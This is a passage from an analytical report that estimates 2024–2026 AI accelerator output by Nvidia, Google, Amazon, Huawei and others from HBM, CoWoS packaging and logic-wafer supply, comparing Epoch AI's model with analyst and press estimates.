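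The model then dates the use of HBM and CoWoS to eight weeks before the sale, and the use of logic to ten weeks before. If a company sells 900,000 accelerators in the second quarter, the model assigns two thirds of their memory and packaging, enough for 600,000, to the first quarter and the rest to the second. It assigns 10/13 of their logic wafers, enough for about 692,000, to the first quarter.

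Unsold accelerators also used parts. Accounting rules value inventory at the cost of production, so Epoch AI estimates that cost for each model and divides Nvidia's inventory by it. It first subtracts the 700,000 unsold H200s, at $3,480 each, from the $8.8 billion of finished goods that Nvidia held in January 2026, then assigns the remaining $6.4 billion or so to Blackwells. For Google and Amazon, whose partners hold the stock, Epoch AI projects sales for early 2026 (about 441,000 TPUs and 390,000 Trainium2s) and counts most of the parts in those chips toward 2025. It also adds the H20s that Nvidia could not export, and dates them to the months when Nvidia probably made them.

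The last step converts accelerators into parts and compares the totals with supply. For example, 100,000 B300s would need about 6,600 CoWoS wafers at 16 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield. They would also need $455 million of HBM at $15 per gigabyte, including the memory lost in failed packages. If 70 percent of the logic dies worked, they would need about 4,800 logic wafers.

Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with different values and reports the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the results. In an earlier, shorter version, Epoch AI drew each input independently, which makes the range too narrow if the errors have a common cause. For example, multiplying three independent factors that are each typically off by 10 percent gives a product that is typically off by about 17 percent, but if all three are 10 percent too high, the product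 is 33 percent too high.

### Results and outside estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 377,000 in 2025. Nvidia's share of TSMC's capacity rose only from 53 to 59 percent, because that capacity also doubled. Its share of the world's HBM, by value, rose from 46 to 69 percent. Part of that rise came from Blackwell's larger memory and part from American export controls, which shut most Chinese buyers out of the market from December 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers together were taking 97 percent of the world's HBM. Their spending on parts rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for 60 percent of the 2025 total.

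The sales data behind the model cover more companies, including the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. In these data, 2025 sales total more than 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

The components model's estimates largely match those from the bank JP Morgan and the research firms TrendForce and Global Semi Research. Its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS share is also close to a forecast in SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025).

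| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia, share of CoWoS, 2025 | 59% | 63% (SemiMedia) |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
| Google, CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom); 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
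| Nvidia, share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD, share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Google, share of HBM, 2025 | 8% | 9% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon, share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

The main disagreement is over Google. JP Morgan's figures are 37 percent higher than Epoch AI's for 2024 and 19 percent higher for 2025, but they cover all of Broadcom's CoWoS wafers, and Broadcom also makes chips for Meta. Meta spent $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, about 12 percent of Broadcom's revenue from custom AI chips. If Meta's chips used the same share of the wafers, JP Morgan's 2024 figure for Google alone would be about 62,000 wafers, still a fifth above Epoch's. Epoch notes that its estimate of Google's share of CoWoS in 2025, 13 percent, matches one published on the SemiWiki forum. But SemiMedia gives 13 percent as Broadcom's share, which would make Google's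 somewhat lower.

Other outside figures fit less well. The forum post *DIGITIMES*, by jiakun0618, relays a report that TSMC was using only 60 percent of its CoWoS capacity. If that had been true throughout 2025, TSMC would have packaged about 387,000 wafers for all its customers, barely more than Epoch assigns to Nvidia alone. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out, so the 60 percent figure probably applies to a short period or to one version of the process.

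The gap for logic is wider than any of those in the table. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* gives a Morgan Stanley forecast of 535,000 wafers for Nvidia. Epoch's share of 7.4 percent of the roughly 3.8 million advanced logic wafers made that year is about 283,000 wafers. If Morgan Stanley meant logic wafers, its forecast is almost twice Epoch's figure. This is consistent with analysts being able to estimate packaging more reliably than logic, but one forecast is weak evidence.

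### A test of the cost estimates

An error in the estimated production cost would make the number of unsold accelerators wrong, but the estimate can be checked against the H20. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20s it could no longer export, removing that value from its books. Epoch AI divided the write-down by the estimated production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 accelerators, the same range that separate reports gave.

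That range implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per H20. Dividing by the selling price of about $11,400 would have given only 167,000 H20s. The cost estimate therefore seems right to within about 10 percent, unless the counts in the other reports came from dividing the same write-down by a similar cost. The H20 is also an older design with one logic die. Most of the inventory the model converts is the more complex Blackwell, and there is no comparable write-down to test its cost.

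A company can still sell accelerators after writing them down. In an earnings call published by AlphaStreet, Nvidia reported selling about $650 million of H20s in the quarter after the write-down. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is 50,000 to 65,000 accelerators. If they came from the written-down stock, an analyst who adds the whole write-down to the year's sales counts them twice. AMD's MI308X was a similar case, and Epoch left out its later sales to avoid double counting.

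### HBM without a known buyer

Epoch AI could not assign 36 percent of the world's HBM for the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to any of the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory at the time, before the American export controls took effect.

SemiAnalysis separately estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, which supports this explanation. If most were 16 GB stacks, they cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or between half and nearly two thirds of the residual. In the next quarter, the residual fell to about $940 million, or 15 percent of supply.

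This is the best evidence so far that accounting for parts can reveal undeclared buying. But the residual existed before the stockpiling began. The four designers took between 64 and 68 percent of HBM in every quarter of 2024, leaving roughly a third unassigned. In dollars, the residual grew from between about $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, but the whole market grew by half over the same period. As a share of the market, the residual changed little until early 2025, when it fell by more than half.

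Part of that fall came from the four American designers, which used about $0.7 billion more HBM between the two quarters while the estimated market shrank by $1.0 billion. The residual doesn't identify the buyers, so the link to China depends on the estimate of Samsung's shipments and on press reports.

If the HBM market in the last quarter of 2024 was 10 percent smaller than estimated, the residual falls by 28 percent, to $1.9 billion. Another Epoch AI page gives the residual as about 38 percent of supply instead of 36, a difference of about $200 million.

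Other quarters have almost no residual. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, the four designers' estimated CoWoS use exceeded supply in many runs of the model. One reason may be that some accelerators were packaged outside TSMC, while the model counts only TSMC's capacity. DIGITIMES forecast 1.313 million wafers worldwide for 2026, an increase of 48 percent, which implies about 887,000 in 2025, well above the roughly 645,000 in Epoch's model.

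The HBM estimate for the last quarter of 2025 has a similar problem, because the model assigns most of Nvidia's year-end stock to that quarter. The residual was about 3 percent of supply, or $340 million, enough to buy the memory for 78,000 B300s at $15 per gigabyte. If the model overstated the four designers' use by 5 percent, other buyers received another $500 million of HBM that the residual doesn't include.

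Annual figures are steadier because they depend less on timing. For 2025, Epoch AI puts the probability that estimated use exceeds supply at about 5 percent for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS. But a few months of stockpiling by one buyer would be harder to see in an annual total.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

The model starts from sales estimates, so totals that fit within supply show only that those estimates are possible. Many other estimates would also fit.

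Amazon's Trainium2 shows how large an error could go unnoticed. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of them by the end of 2025, mainly from the size of two data center sites. After Amazon gave its own figure, Epoch AI cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March 2026. The old estimate had about 900,000 more Trainium2s shipping in 2025 than the new one. At 96 GB each and $15 per gigabyte, their memory would have cost about $1.3 billion, less than 4 percent of that year's HBM. The four designers already accounted for 90 percent of the HBM, so the extra accelerators would still have fitted within supply. (This calculation does not come from a source.)

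Nvidia's statements are a better test of the sales estimates than the supply of parts. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hoppers (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which puts its Blackwell count about 15 percent below Nvidia's. The Hopper figures agree partly by design, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions after fixing a programming error that had kept the count down. Without the higher prices, its Hopper estimate would have been further above Nvidia's figure.

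The outside estimates may also share sources with the model. Nenni's forum post was one of Epoch's sources for TSMC's 2025 capacity. Days after it appeared, SemiMedia published the same capacity range together with the 63 percent forecast for Nvidia. The 59 and 63 percent figures are therefore probably shares of the same estimated total. JP Morgan has not published its method, so nobody outside the bank can tell whether it also started from Nvidia's revenue.

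### From packaging back to accelerators

An independent count has to start from packaging and leave sales out until the end, so it first needs outside figures for Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2025. IDC (2024) put TSMC's target for the year at 660,000 wafers. Chen and Shen reported in *Nvidia secures 60% of TSMC's doubled CoWoS capacity for 2025* that Nvidia would take up to 60 percent, which would be 396,000 wafers. SemiMedia's figure of 63 percent would be about 416,000. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*, relays a UBS forecast of 678,000 wafers for 2026, almost 40 percent more than the year before, which implies about 484,000 for 2025.

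All of these exceed Epoch's 377,000. Weng, in *Global CoWoS and CoWoS-like packaging capacity demand to surge 113% on year*, forecast 380,000 wafers for CoWoS-L alone, not counting any for Hoppers.

The count should include accelerators that Nvidia packaged but had not yet sold. The table adds these to the earlier estimate of 4.5 million sales and subtracts accelerators packaged in 2024. No source gives this total or the counts that follow.

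| Nvidia accelerators | Millions |
|---|---|
| Sold in 2025 | 4.5 |
| H200s in stock at the end of 2025 | 0.7 |
| H20s written down | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Finished Blackwells in stock, January 2026 | 0.5 to 0.85 |
| Unfinished Blackwells already in packaging, January 2026 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Packaged in 2024 | −1.1 |
| **Packaged in 2025** | **6.0 to 6.6** |

The Blackwell rows use a production cost of about $7,500 per GPU. The low figure for finished Blackwells assumes only 70 percent of Nvidia's finished goods were data-center GPUs. The deduction for 2024 covers two thirds of the roughly 1.2 million accelerators sold in the first quarter of 2025 and about half of the H20s. Some of the stock counted in January 2026 will have entered packaging that month, so the total may be slightly high.

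The conversion from wafers to accelerators assumes 16 Blackwells or 32 Hoppers per wafer and a 95 percent yield. The unsold H200s and the H20s packaged in 2025 would by themselves have needed about 35,000 wafers, so a reasonable minimum for Hoppers' share of Nvidia's wafers is close to a tenth.

| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | Accelerators if a tenth carried Hoppers | Accelerators if a quarter carried Hoppers |
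|---|---|---|
| 377,000 (Epoch AI) | 6.3 million | 7.2 million |
| 396,000 (60% of IDC's total) | 6.6 million | 7.5 million |
| 416,000 (63% of IDC's total) | 7.0 million | 7.9 million |
| 484,000 (implied by UBS) | 8.1 million | 9.2 million |

The lowest outside figure, 6.6 million, just reaches the top of the sales-based range, and the highest is about 2.6 million above the range. Errors in the sales estimates may explain some of the gap. If Epoch undercounted Blackwells through October by nearly half a million, as Huang's statement suggests, correcting for that would raise the range to roughly 6.5 to 7.1 million. The counts from 396,000 and 416,000 wafers would then fall within the range if about a tenth of the wafers carried Hoppers. Nvidia may also have used fewer wafers than it was forecast to book.

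The number of packages per wafer may be wrong as well. Zuhair reports that UBS expected Nvidia to make 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, or about 11 for each of its 678,000 wafers. Rubin's packages may be larger, and wafers that TSMC packages late in the year become accelerators sold in the next, so a lower ratio in 2026 is not surprising. But if 11 were also right for 2025, the outside figures would give between 4.4 million and 5.3 million accelerators, well below the range based on sales. An analyst with only these public packaging figures could have put Nvidia's 2025 output anywhere from 4.4 million to 9.2 million, a wider range than the one based on sales.

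Analysts have made forecasts this way, with mixed results. In 2023, according to TrendForce, JP Morgan expected TSMC's planned expansion to supply Nvidia with 4.1 million to 4.2 million H100s in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers that year. Analysts thought Nvidia shipped roughly 1 million H20s, which also needed CoWoS. If Epoch AI's figure excludes them, the forecast was about 12 percent too high. If it includes them, the forecast was more than 50 percent too high.

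Morgan Stanley did better with Trainium2. In early 2025 it used the CoWoS wafers allocated to Amazon's chips to forecast production of 1.1 million to 1.4 million that year. A later estimate by You and colleagues treated this as too low, because the data center evidence pointed to about 2 million. After Amazon gave its total, Epoch AI revised its own estimate for 2025 to about 1.1 million. In this case the packaging forecast was much closer than the estimate from satellite images of data centers and Amazon's statements about them. Morgan Stanley had the advantage of knowing, or having guessed correctly, how many wafers were for one particular accelerator.

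## What did memory records reveal about Huawei's output, and what did they miss?

Huawei is a harder test of this method than Nvidia because analysts had to estimate its output from parts instead of starting with sales. For 2025, memory gave a much lower and more realistic limit on output than logic dies did. The forecast for 2026 was badly wrong, mainly because Huawei began making an accelerator that probably contains no HBM.

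### The count for 2025

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) adds up the parts that Huawei could use. It estimates that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in breach of American export controls, and that Chinese companies had bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these stacks, including the 7 million from December 2024 that may account for much of Epoch AI's unassigned HBM in that quarter.

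Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that every stack went to Huawei, that Huawei put all of them into 910Cs, and that every package worked. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages worked, which would lower the figure to 1.04 million.

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's actual output at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Of the 2025 total, 653,000 were 910Cs. The rest were presumably 910Bs, an older model with one logic die and 64 GB of memory, or four 16 GB stacks. If all of the 2024 accelerators were 910Bs too, the two years' output contained about 7.9 million stacks, or 60 percent of the 13 million. (This calculation does not come from a source.)

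The memory figures alone could not have produced the estimate of 805,000, because they set a ceiling of 1.6 million, well above both that estimate and another of just 200,000. Patel and colleagues rejected the lower estimate because they thought SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make far more dies than that.

A teardown of a 910C supports their account of where the parts came from. It found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. But it can't show how many accelerators Huawei made.

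### What the logic dies would have suggested

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. Adding the 2.9 million from TSMC gives 5.4 million, enough for 2.7 million 910Cs. But they thought Huawei made only 1.3 million accelerators in 2024 and 2025, which needed about 2 million dies, not counting those lost in packaging. An analyst who assumed that Huawei packaged every available die would have counted more than twice as many dies as it used.

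For 2025 alone, a count based on the dies from SMIC would have given almost 1.5 million accelerators instead of 805,000. In the same article, Patel and colleagues say Huawei could have made 1.175 million that year if it had had enough HBM. They don't explain the difference, but both figures are far above their estimate of Huawei's output.

Records of SMIC's total wafer output would have been even less useful, because SMIC makes phone processors on the same lines. Patel and colleagues conservatively put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimeters, so the formula used earlier for interposers gives about 80 dies per wafer. If half of them work, each percentage point of that capacity is enough for 108,000 910Cs a year. An analyst who misjudged the Ascend line's share by five points would therefore be wrong by 540,000 accelerators,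 two thirds of the estimate for 2025. (The yield is hypothetical.)

Huawei had more dies than it could match with memory, so the number of dies TSMC made for it would be a poor guide to its output, even though TSMC could probably count them very accurately from its own records.

HBM records gave the tighter limit on Huawei's output in 2025 because HBM was the scarcest part. Chinese trade negotiators seem to have agreed that it was the scarcest, since according to Patel and colleagues they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on TSMC's services or lithography tools. If Huawei had been short of logic dies instead, records of logic wafers would have given the tighter limit.

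### The forecast and the estimate for 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. It would then depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, which they thought would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. They calculated that this was enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, although 300,000 would need 2.4 million stacks. Without more foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall by more than 60 percent.

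In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would instead make 1.5 million accelerators that year, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows which memory they use. Epoch AI gives the total computing capacity, but the split between the 950 series and the 910Cs does not come from a source. It assumes that each 950-series accelerator equals about half an H100 and assigns the remaining capacity to the 910Cs.

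| Accelerator | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, including stock saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The forecast and the estimate give nearly the same number of accelerators with Chinese memory, but only because two differences cancel out. Patel and colleagues assumed eight stacks per accelerator, while the 950DT has four. The estimate's 240,000 accelerators therefore contain 960,000 stacks, about half the 2 million in the forecast. With no losses, 2 million stacks would be enough for 500,000 950DTs.

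Memory that the forecast left out explains almost all of the gap of about 1.2 million accelerators. The 950PR accounts for 750,000, leftover stock for 280,000 and smuggling for 230,000. The smuggling figure includes 150,000 910Cs from the table's second row, because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its own stock to make that many in 2026.

### An accelerator without HBM

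The 950PR has 128 GB of memory, as much as a 910C, but half the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks it probably uses something like LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. CXMT already made LPDDR in large quantities. A photograph said to show the 950PR supports this, because the memory seems to sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

The identification is uncertain. Huawei appears to call this memory HiBL 1.0, which Tom's Hardware describes as a proprietary type, and Epoch AI says CXMT may have designed a hybrid. If the 950PR contains a form of HBM, analysts have badly underestimated China's HBM output.

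Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slower memory does less harm there than when the model is writing its answer. This let Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues considered LPDDR in 2025 but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They may have been right about a single accelerator that handles both stages, but Huawei divided the stages between two accelerators.

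HBM supply does not limit how many accelerators Huawei can build if they don't use HBM. With perfect HBM records for 2026, an analyst would have counted about 750,000 accelerators, half of Epoch AI's total. Those accelerators would have made up about 57 percent of the computing capacity, because the 910C is more powerful than the 950PR.

CXMT's records of ordinary memory would not fill the gap unless they named the customer. The 950PRs would need 96 million GB, which is roughly 1 to 3 percent of what CXMT's wafers could supply in a year. A 5 percent error in CXMT's total output would be larger than all of the memory in the 950PRs. (This estimate does not come from a source. It uses CXMT's wafer capacity and the amount of memory it gets from each wafer.)

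Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than counting them from parts, and checked only that CXMT could plausibly make enough LPDDR for them. Epoch AI also notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But that is also Huawei's own expectation, so the figures may match only because both press reports describe the same plan.

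### Stock from earlier years

Leftover HBM is a less serious problem, because a limit based on memory still works if it covers all the years in which Huawei could have used the stock. The 2026 forecast effectively assumed that the stock would be gone by the start of the year.

Epoch AI estimates how many memory stacks Huawei had left. It attributes to Huawei 80 percent of 13 million 16 GB stacks, or 10.4 million, and subtracts those used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs made in late 2024 and 2025. Those accelerators contain 6.1 million stacks, and at a packaging yield of 80 percent Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. At the same yield, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 working 910Cs.

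Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on the result. If *h* is Huawei's share of the stacks and *y* is the packaging yield, the number of accelerators it can still make, in millions, is:

(13 × *h* × *y* − 6.08) / 8

| Huawei's share | Packaging yield | 910Cs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 150,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| 80% | 90% | 410,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
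| 90% | 80% | 410,000 |

The starting date matters as well. If all the accelerators that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 used memory from the same 13 million stacks, and the 2024 models were all 910Bs, only enough would remain for about 60,000 910Cs. That is close to their prediction that the stock would run out. Epoch AI gets a larger remainder mainly because it subtracts only the accelerators that Huawei made from late 2024 onward. (These alternatives do not come from a source.)

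No public estimate starts from a count of the stacks that Huawei and its packagers actually held at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI's most speculative input is its estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI looked for unusually high revenue at two distributors, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted it to memory capacity at $15 per gigabyte. It then assumed that 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei. Epoch AI says the result should be read as a scenario.

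The assumed price of $15 per gigabyte may be too low. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45, the same revenue would have bought a third as much memory, enough for about 77,000 accelerators instead of 230,000. The effect could be smaller, since the distributors may not have received the whole markup. On the other hand, the two companies' revenue would not include memory that arrived by other routes.

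Accounts also differ on how much smuggling continued. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that one large channel had closed after its exposure, but warned that there could be others. Wang, Xie and Patel wrote in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (June 2026) that some Chinese companies were still obtaining foreign HBM3.

Smuggling affects a national count much more than a world count. Samsung's production records include smuggled stacks, so they still give an upper limit on how many accelerators the world can make. But the sales record for a smuggled stack may name a buyer outside China. An analyst who added up only the sales to China would then get a ceiling for Huawei that was too low, with no sign that anything was missing.

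### How much HBM does China make?

Estimates of Chinese HBM output for 2026 differ by more than a factor of three. SemiAnalysis forecast 2 million stacks, while Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, gave a best guess of about 7 million "dies". They must have meant stacks, because they calculated that 7 million were enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each and a 70 percent yield. Seven million single memory dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 accelerators.

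Wang and colleagues give enough detail to check both figures. They estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use about 30,000 by the end of 2026. For its eight-layer HBM3, they assume that 35 percent of memory dies are usable and that 70 percent of stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

The rest of this calculation does not come from a source. At that yield, a wafer makes about 16 eight-layer stacks, instead of 65 without losses. At 30,000 wafers a month all year, CXMT would have used 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI divides output by four to account for the gradual increase and the five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. That leaves about 90,000 wafers, or nearly 1.5 million stacks.

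Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all the HBM from XMC, which makes a tenth as much. That would give Huawei about 1.2 million stacks. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so at an 80 percent packaging yield Huawei could make about 250,000 of these chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

By the same method, 7 million stacks would need about 440,000 wafers. CXMT would fall short even if it had used 30,000 wafers a month all year, so Grunewald and Akula's figure now looks much too high, though they called their estimates highly uncertain.

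CXMT's total DRAM output is as poor a starting point as total logic wafers. HBM would take only about 9 percent of CXMT's DRAM wafers by the end of 2026, so a 5 percent error in the total would become an error of almost 60 percent in the HBM estimate.

CXMT's application to list on the Shanghai stock exchange gives a rough upper limit on its HBM sales in 2025. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary memory (DDR and LPDDR) made up roughly 99 percent of its $8.6 billion revenue. If all the rest was HBM, CXMT sold about $86 million of it, or about 360,000 stacks of 16 GB at $15 per gigabyte. Because the percentage is rounded, the limit could be 50 percent higher. The prospectus does not mention HBM, and CXMT has not announced how much of the money it raises will go to HBM.

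### The reports from late 2026

CXMT has since begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a newer generation, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October 2026, Popa relayed Reuters' figures of a 20 to 30 percent yield at CXMT, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. Hess (2026) gives the same range for CXMT in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*.

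If this range applied to the 90,000 wafers above, they would make between 1.2 million and 1.8 million stacks. At SK Hynix's yield, they would make about 4 million. An analyst who knew CXMT's wafer numbers exactly but used SK Hynix's yield would count more than twice as many stacks as there were.

CXMT's new HBM3E memory will add little or nothing to Huawei's output in 2026. Reuters' sources expected limited production to start within two months, and finishing an accelerator takes several more months. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could begin in 2027.

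The source of Huawei's current HBM is still unclear. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The lack of volume production is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs, which would contain almost a million Chinese stacks. Either Huawei has a supplier that outsiders have missed, some of the memory is foreign, or Huawei is making fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thought.

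Huawei may make the memory itself. ChinaTechNews.com's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) relays claims that Huawei runs DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker. Huawei denies this. Two days after Downing's article, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would soon disclose an HBM design with twice as many data pins in the same area as its competitors' chips. A design alone does not show who manufactures the stacks or how many they make.

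Prices suggest that HBM was still scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei had raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). The increase fits a memory shortage better than a large unknown supply, although strong demand could also have caused it.

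Even if Chinese factories supplied no HBM to Huawei in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall only from 1.5 million accelerators to 1.26 million. An error about the 950PR could change the total much more. Chinese supply will matter more if CXMT expands as planned. Wang and colleagues expect it to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM by 2028, or 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1 percent in 2025. A growing share of the memory in Huawei's accelerators would then appear only in Chinese companies' records.

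### Do the estimates confirm one another?

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascends for 2025 almost equals the SemiAnalysis figure, but the two are not independent. Epoch AI's model for later years uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers, and its stockpile calculation starts with the same 13 million stacks.

Grunewald and Akula also arrive at 13 million stacks and 1.6 million 910Cs. They attribute all the stacks to Samsung, whereas Patel and colleagues attribute 1.6 million of the stacks to other suppliers and routes. Since the total is the same, this looks more like a different reading of one estimate than a second count, and an error in that total would make all three accounts wrong.

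Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also take a position on policy, arguing that no HBM should be allowed into China and that controls on CXMT should be stricter. Grunewald and Akula want tighter controls too. A forecast of falling output in China supports the argument that the existing controls work. That doesn't make it dishonest, and SemiAnalysis stated that the forecast assumed no smuggling. But its assumptions about smuggling, leftover stock and LPDDR all lowered its estimate of Huawei's output relative to Epoch AI's later one.

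### Records from Chinese packagers

Packaging records could settle much of this, because a packager would handle the 950PR as well as the models with HBM. DIGITIMES had already linked Huawei's orders to SJ Semiconductor, which has since applied to list in Shanghai. TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that the company planned to raise 4.8 billion yuan (about $700 million) and spend roughly 4 billion of it on 3D packaging. These figures are for future capacity and don't show how much the company has produced.

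A machine-translated Chinese report, *Cherry Crystal Microtech submitted its registration for the Innovation Board IPO*, cites the prospectus for the claim that SJ Semiconductor has the largest capacity in mainland China for bumping 12-inch wafers. Bumping adds the solder contacts that connect a die to its package. Phone processors and many other chips also need it, so an exact count of bumped wafers would not show how many accelerators were made.

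There appears to be no public figure for how many accelerator packages are made by SJ Semiconductor or by JCET and Tongfu, two of China's largest packagers, so Chinese listing documents can't yet replace the missing memory records.

The companies' internal records could be more useful than those of a foreign memory maker. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make and stack their memory dies in-house. According to Patel and colleagues, JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack dies for CXMT, so wafers would pass from one company to another before they become HBM. CXMT would record the wafers it sent, and the packager would record the wafers it received and the working stacks it returned. An inspector could compare these records to find the actual assembly yield, which outsiders now have to guess.

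## Which AI chips bypass these steps, and what else passes through them?

It was fair to say in 2025 that nearly every data-center accelerator needed HBM and CoWoS, but this is less accurate for 2026. Huawei probably left HBM out of half its Ascend chips that year (the 950PRs), and Nvidia began mass-producing an AI chip without HBM. Packaging records can also make accelerator counts too high, because server processors and network chips use CoWoS too.

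### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

A designer can avoid HBM by storing the model in static RAM (SRAM) on the logic die. SRAM is fast, but it takes up so much silicon that each chip holds very little data.

Nvidia's Groq 3 works this way, using technology licensed from the startup Groq. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that mass production had begun (권, 2026, *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*). Samsung makes all of the chips, and each rack holds 256. Nvidia intends its GPUs for training and general computing, and the Groq 3 for inference (running a finished model to answer users). The first customer is the cloud company Nebius, but the size of its order is not public.

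The best evidence of volume is Wang (2026), *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, which puts Samsung's input for the chip at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. The rest of this estimate uses unsourced assumptions. If the die measures about 750 square millimeters, 70 fit on a wafer. If two to six months' worth of wafers became finished chips in 2026 and 50 to 85 percent of the dies worked, Nvidia received between 700,000 and 3.6 million chips. If each does a quarter to three fifths as much arithmetic as an H100, the total is between 175,000 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

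Neither HBM nor CoWoS records would include these chips. Samsung's wafer records would be a good source for counting Groq 3 chips, though, because Samsung makes all of the chips and each working die is a complete processor with its own memory.

Cerebras, an American company, makes a single chip from almost an entire wafer and sells it for training and inference. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), its quarterly hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million in a year, while revenue from cloud and other services rose 265 percent to $141.9 million. At a hypothetical $2 million per system, hardware sales would have fallen from about 48 systems a quarter to 34. But Cerebras also has to build the systems it rents out, so its total production may have risen.

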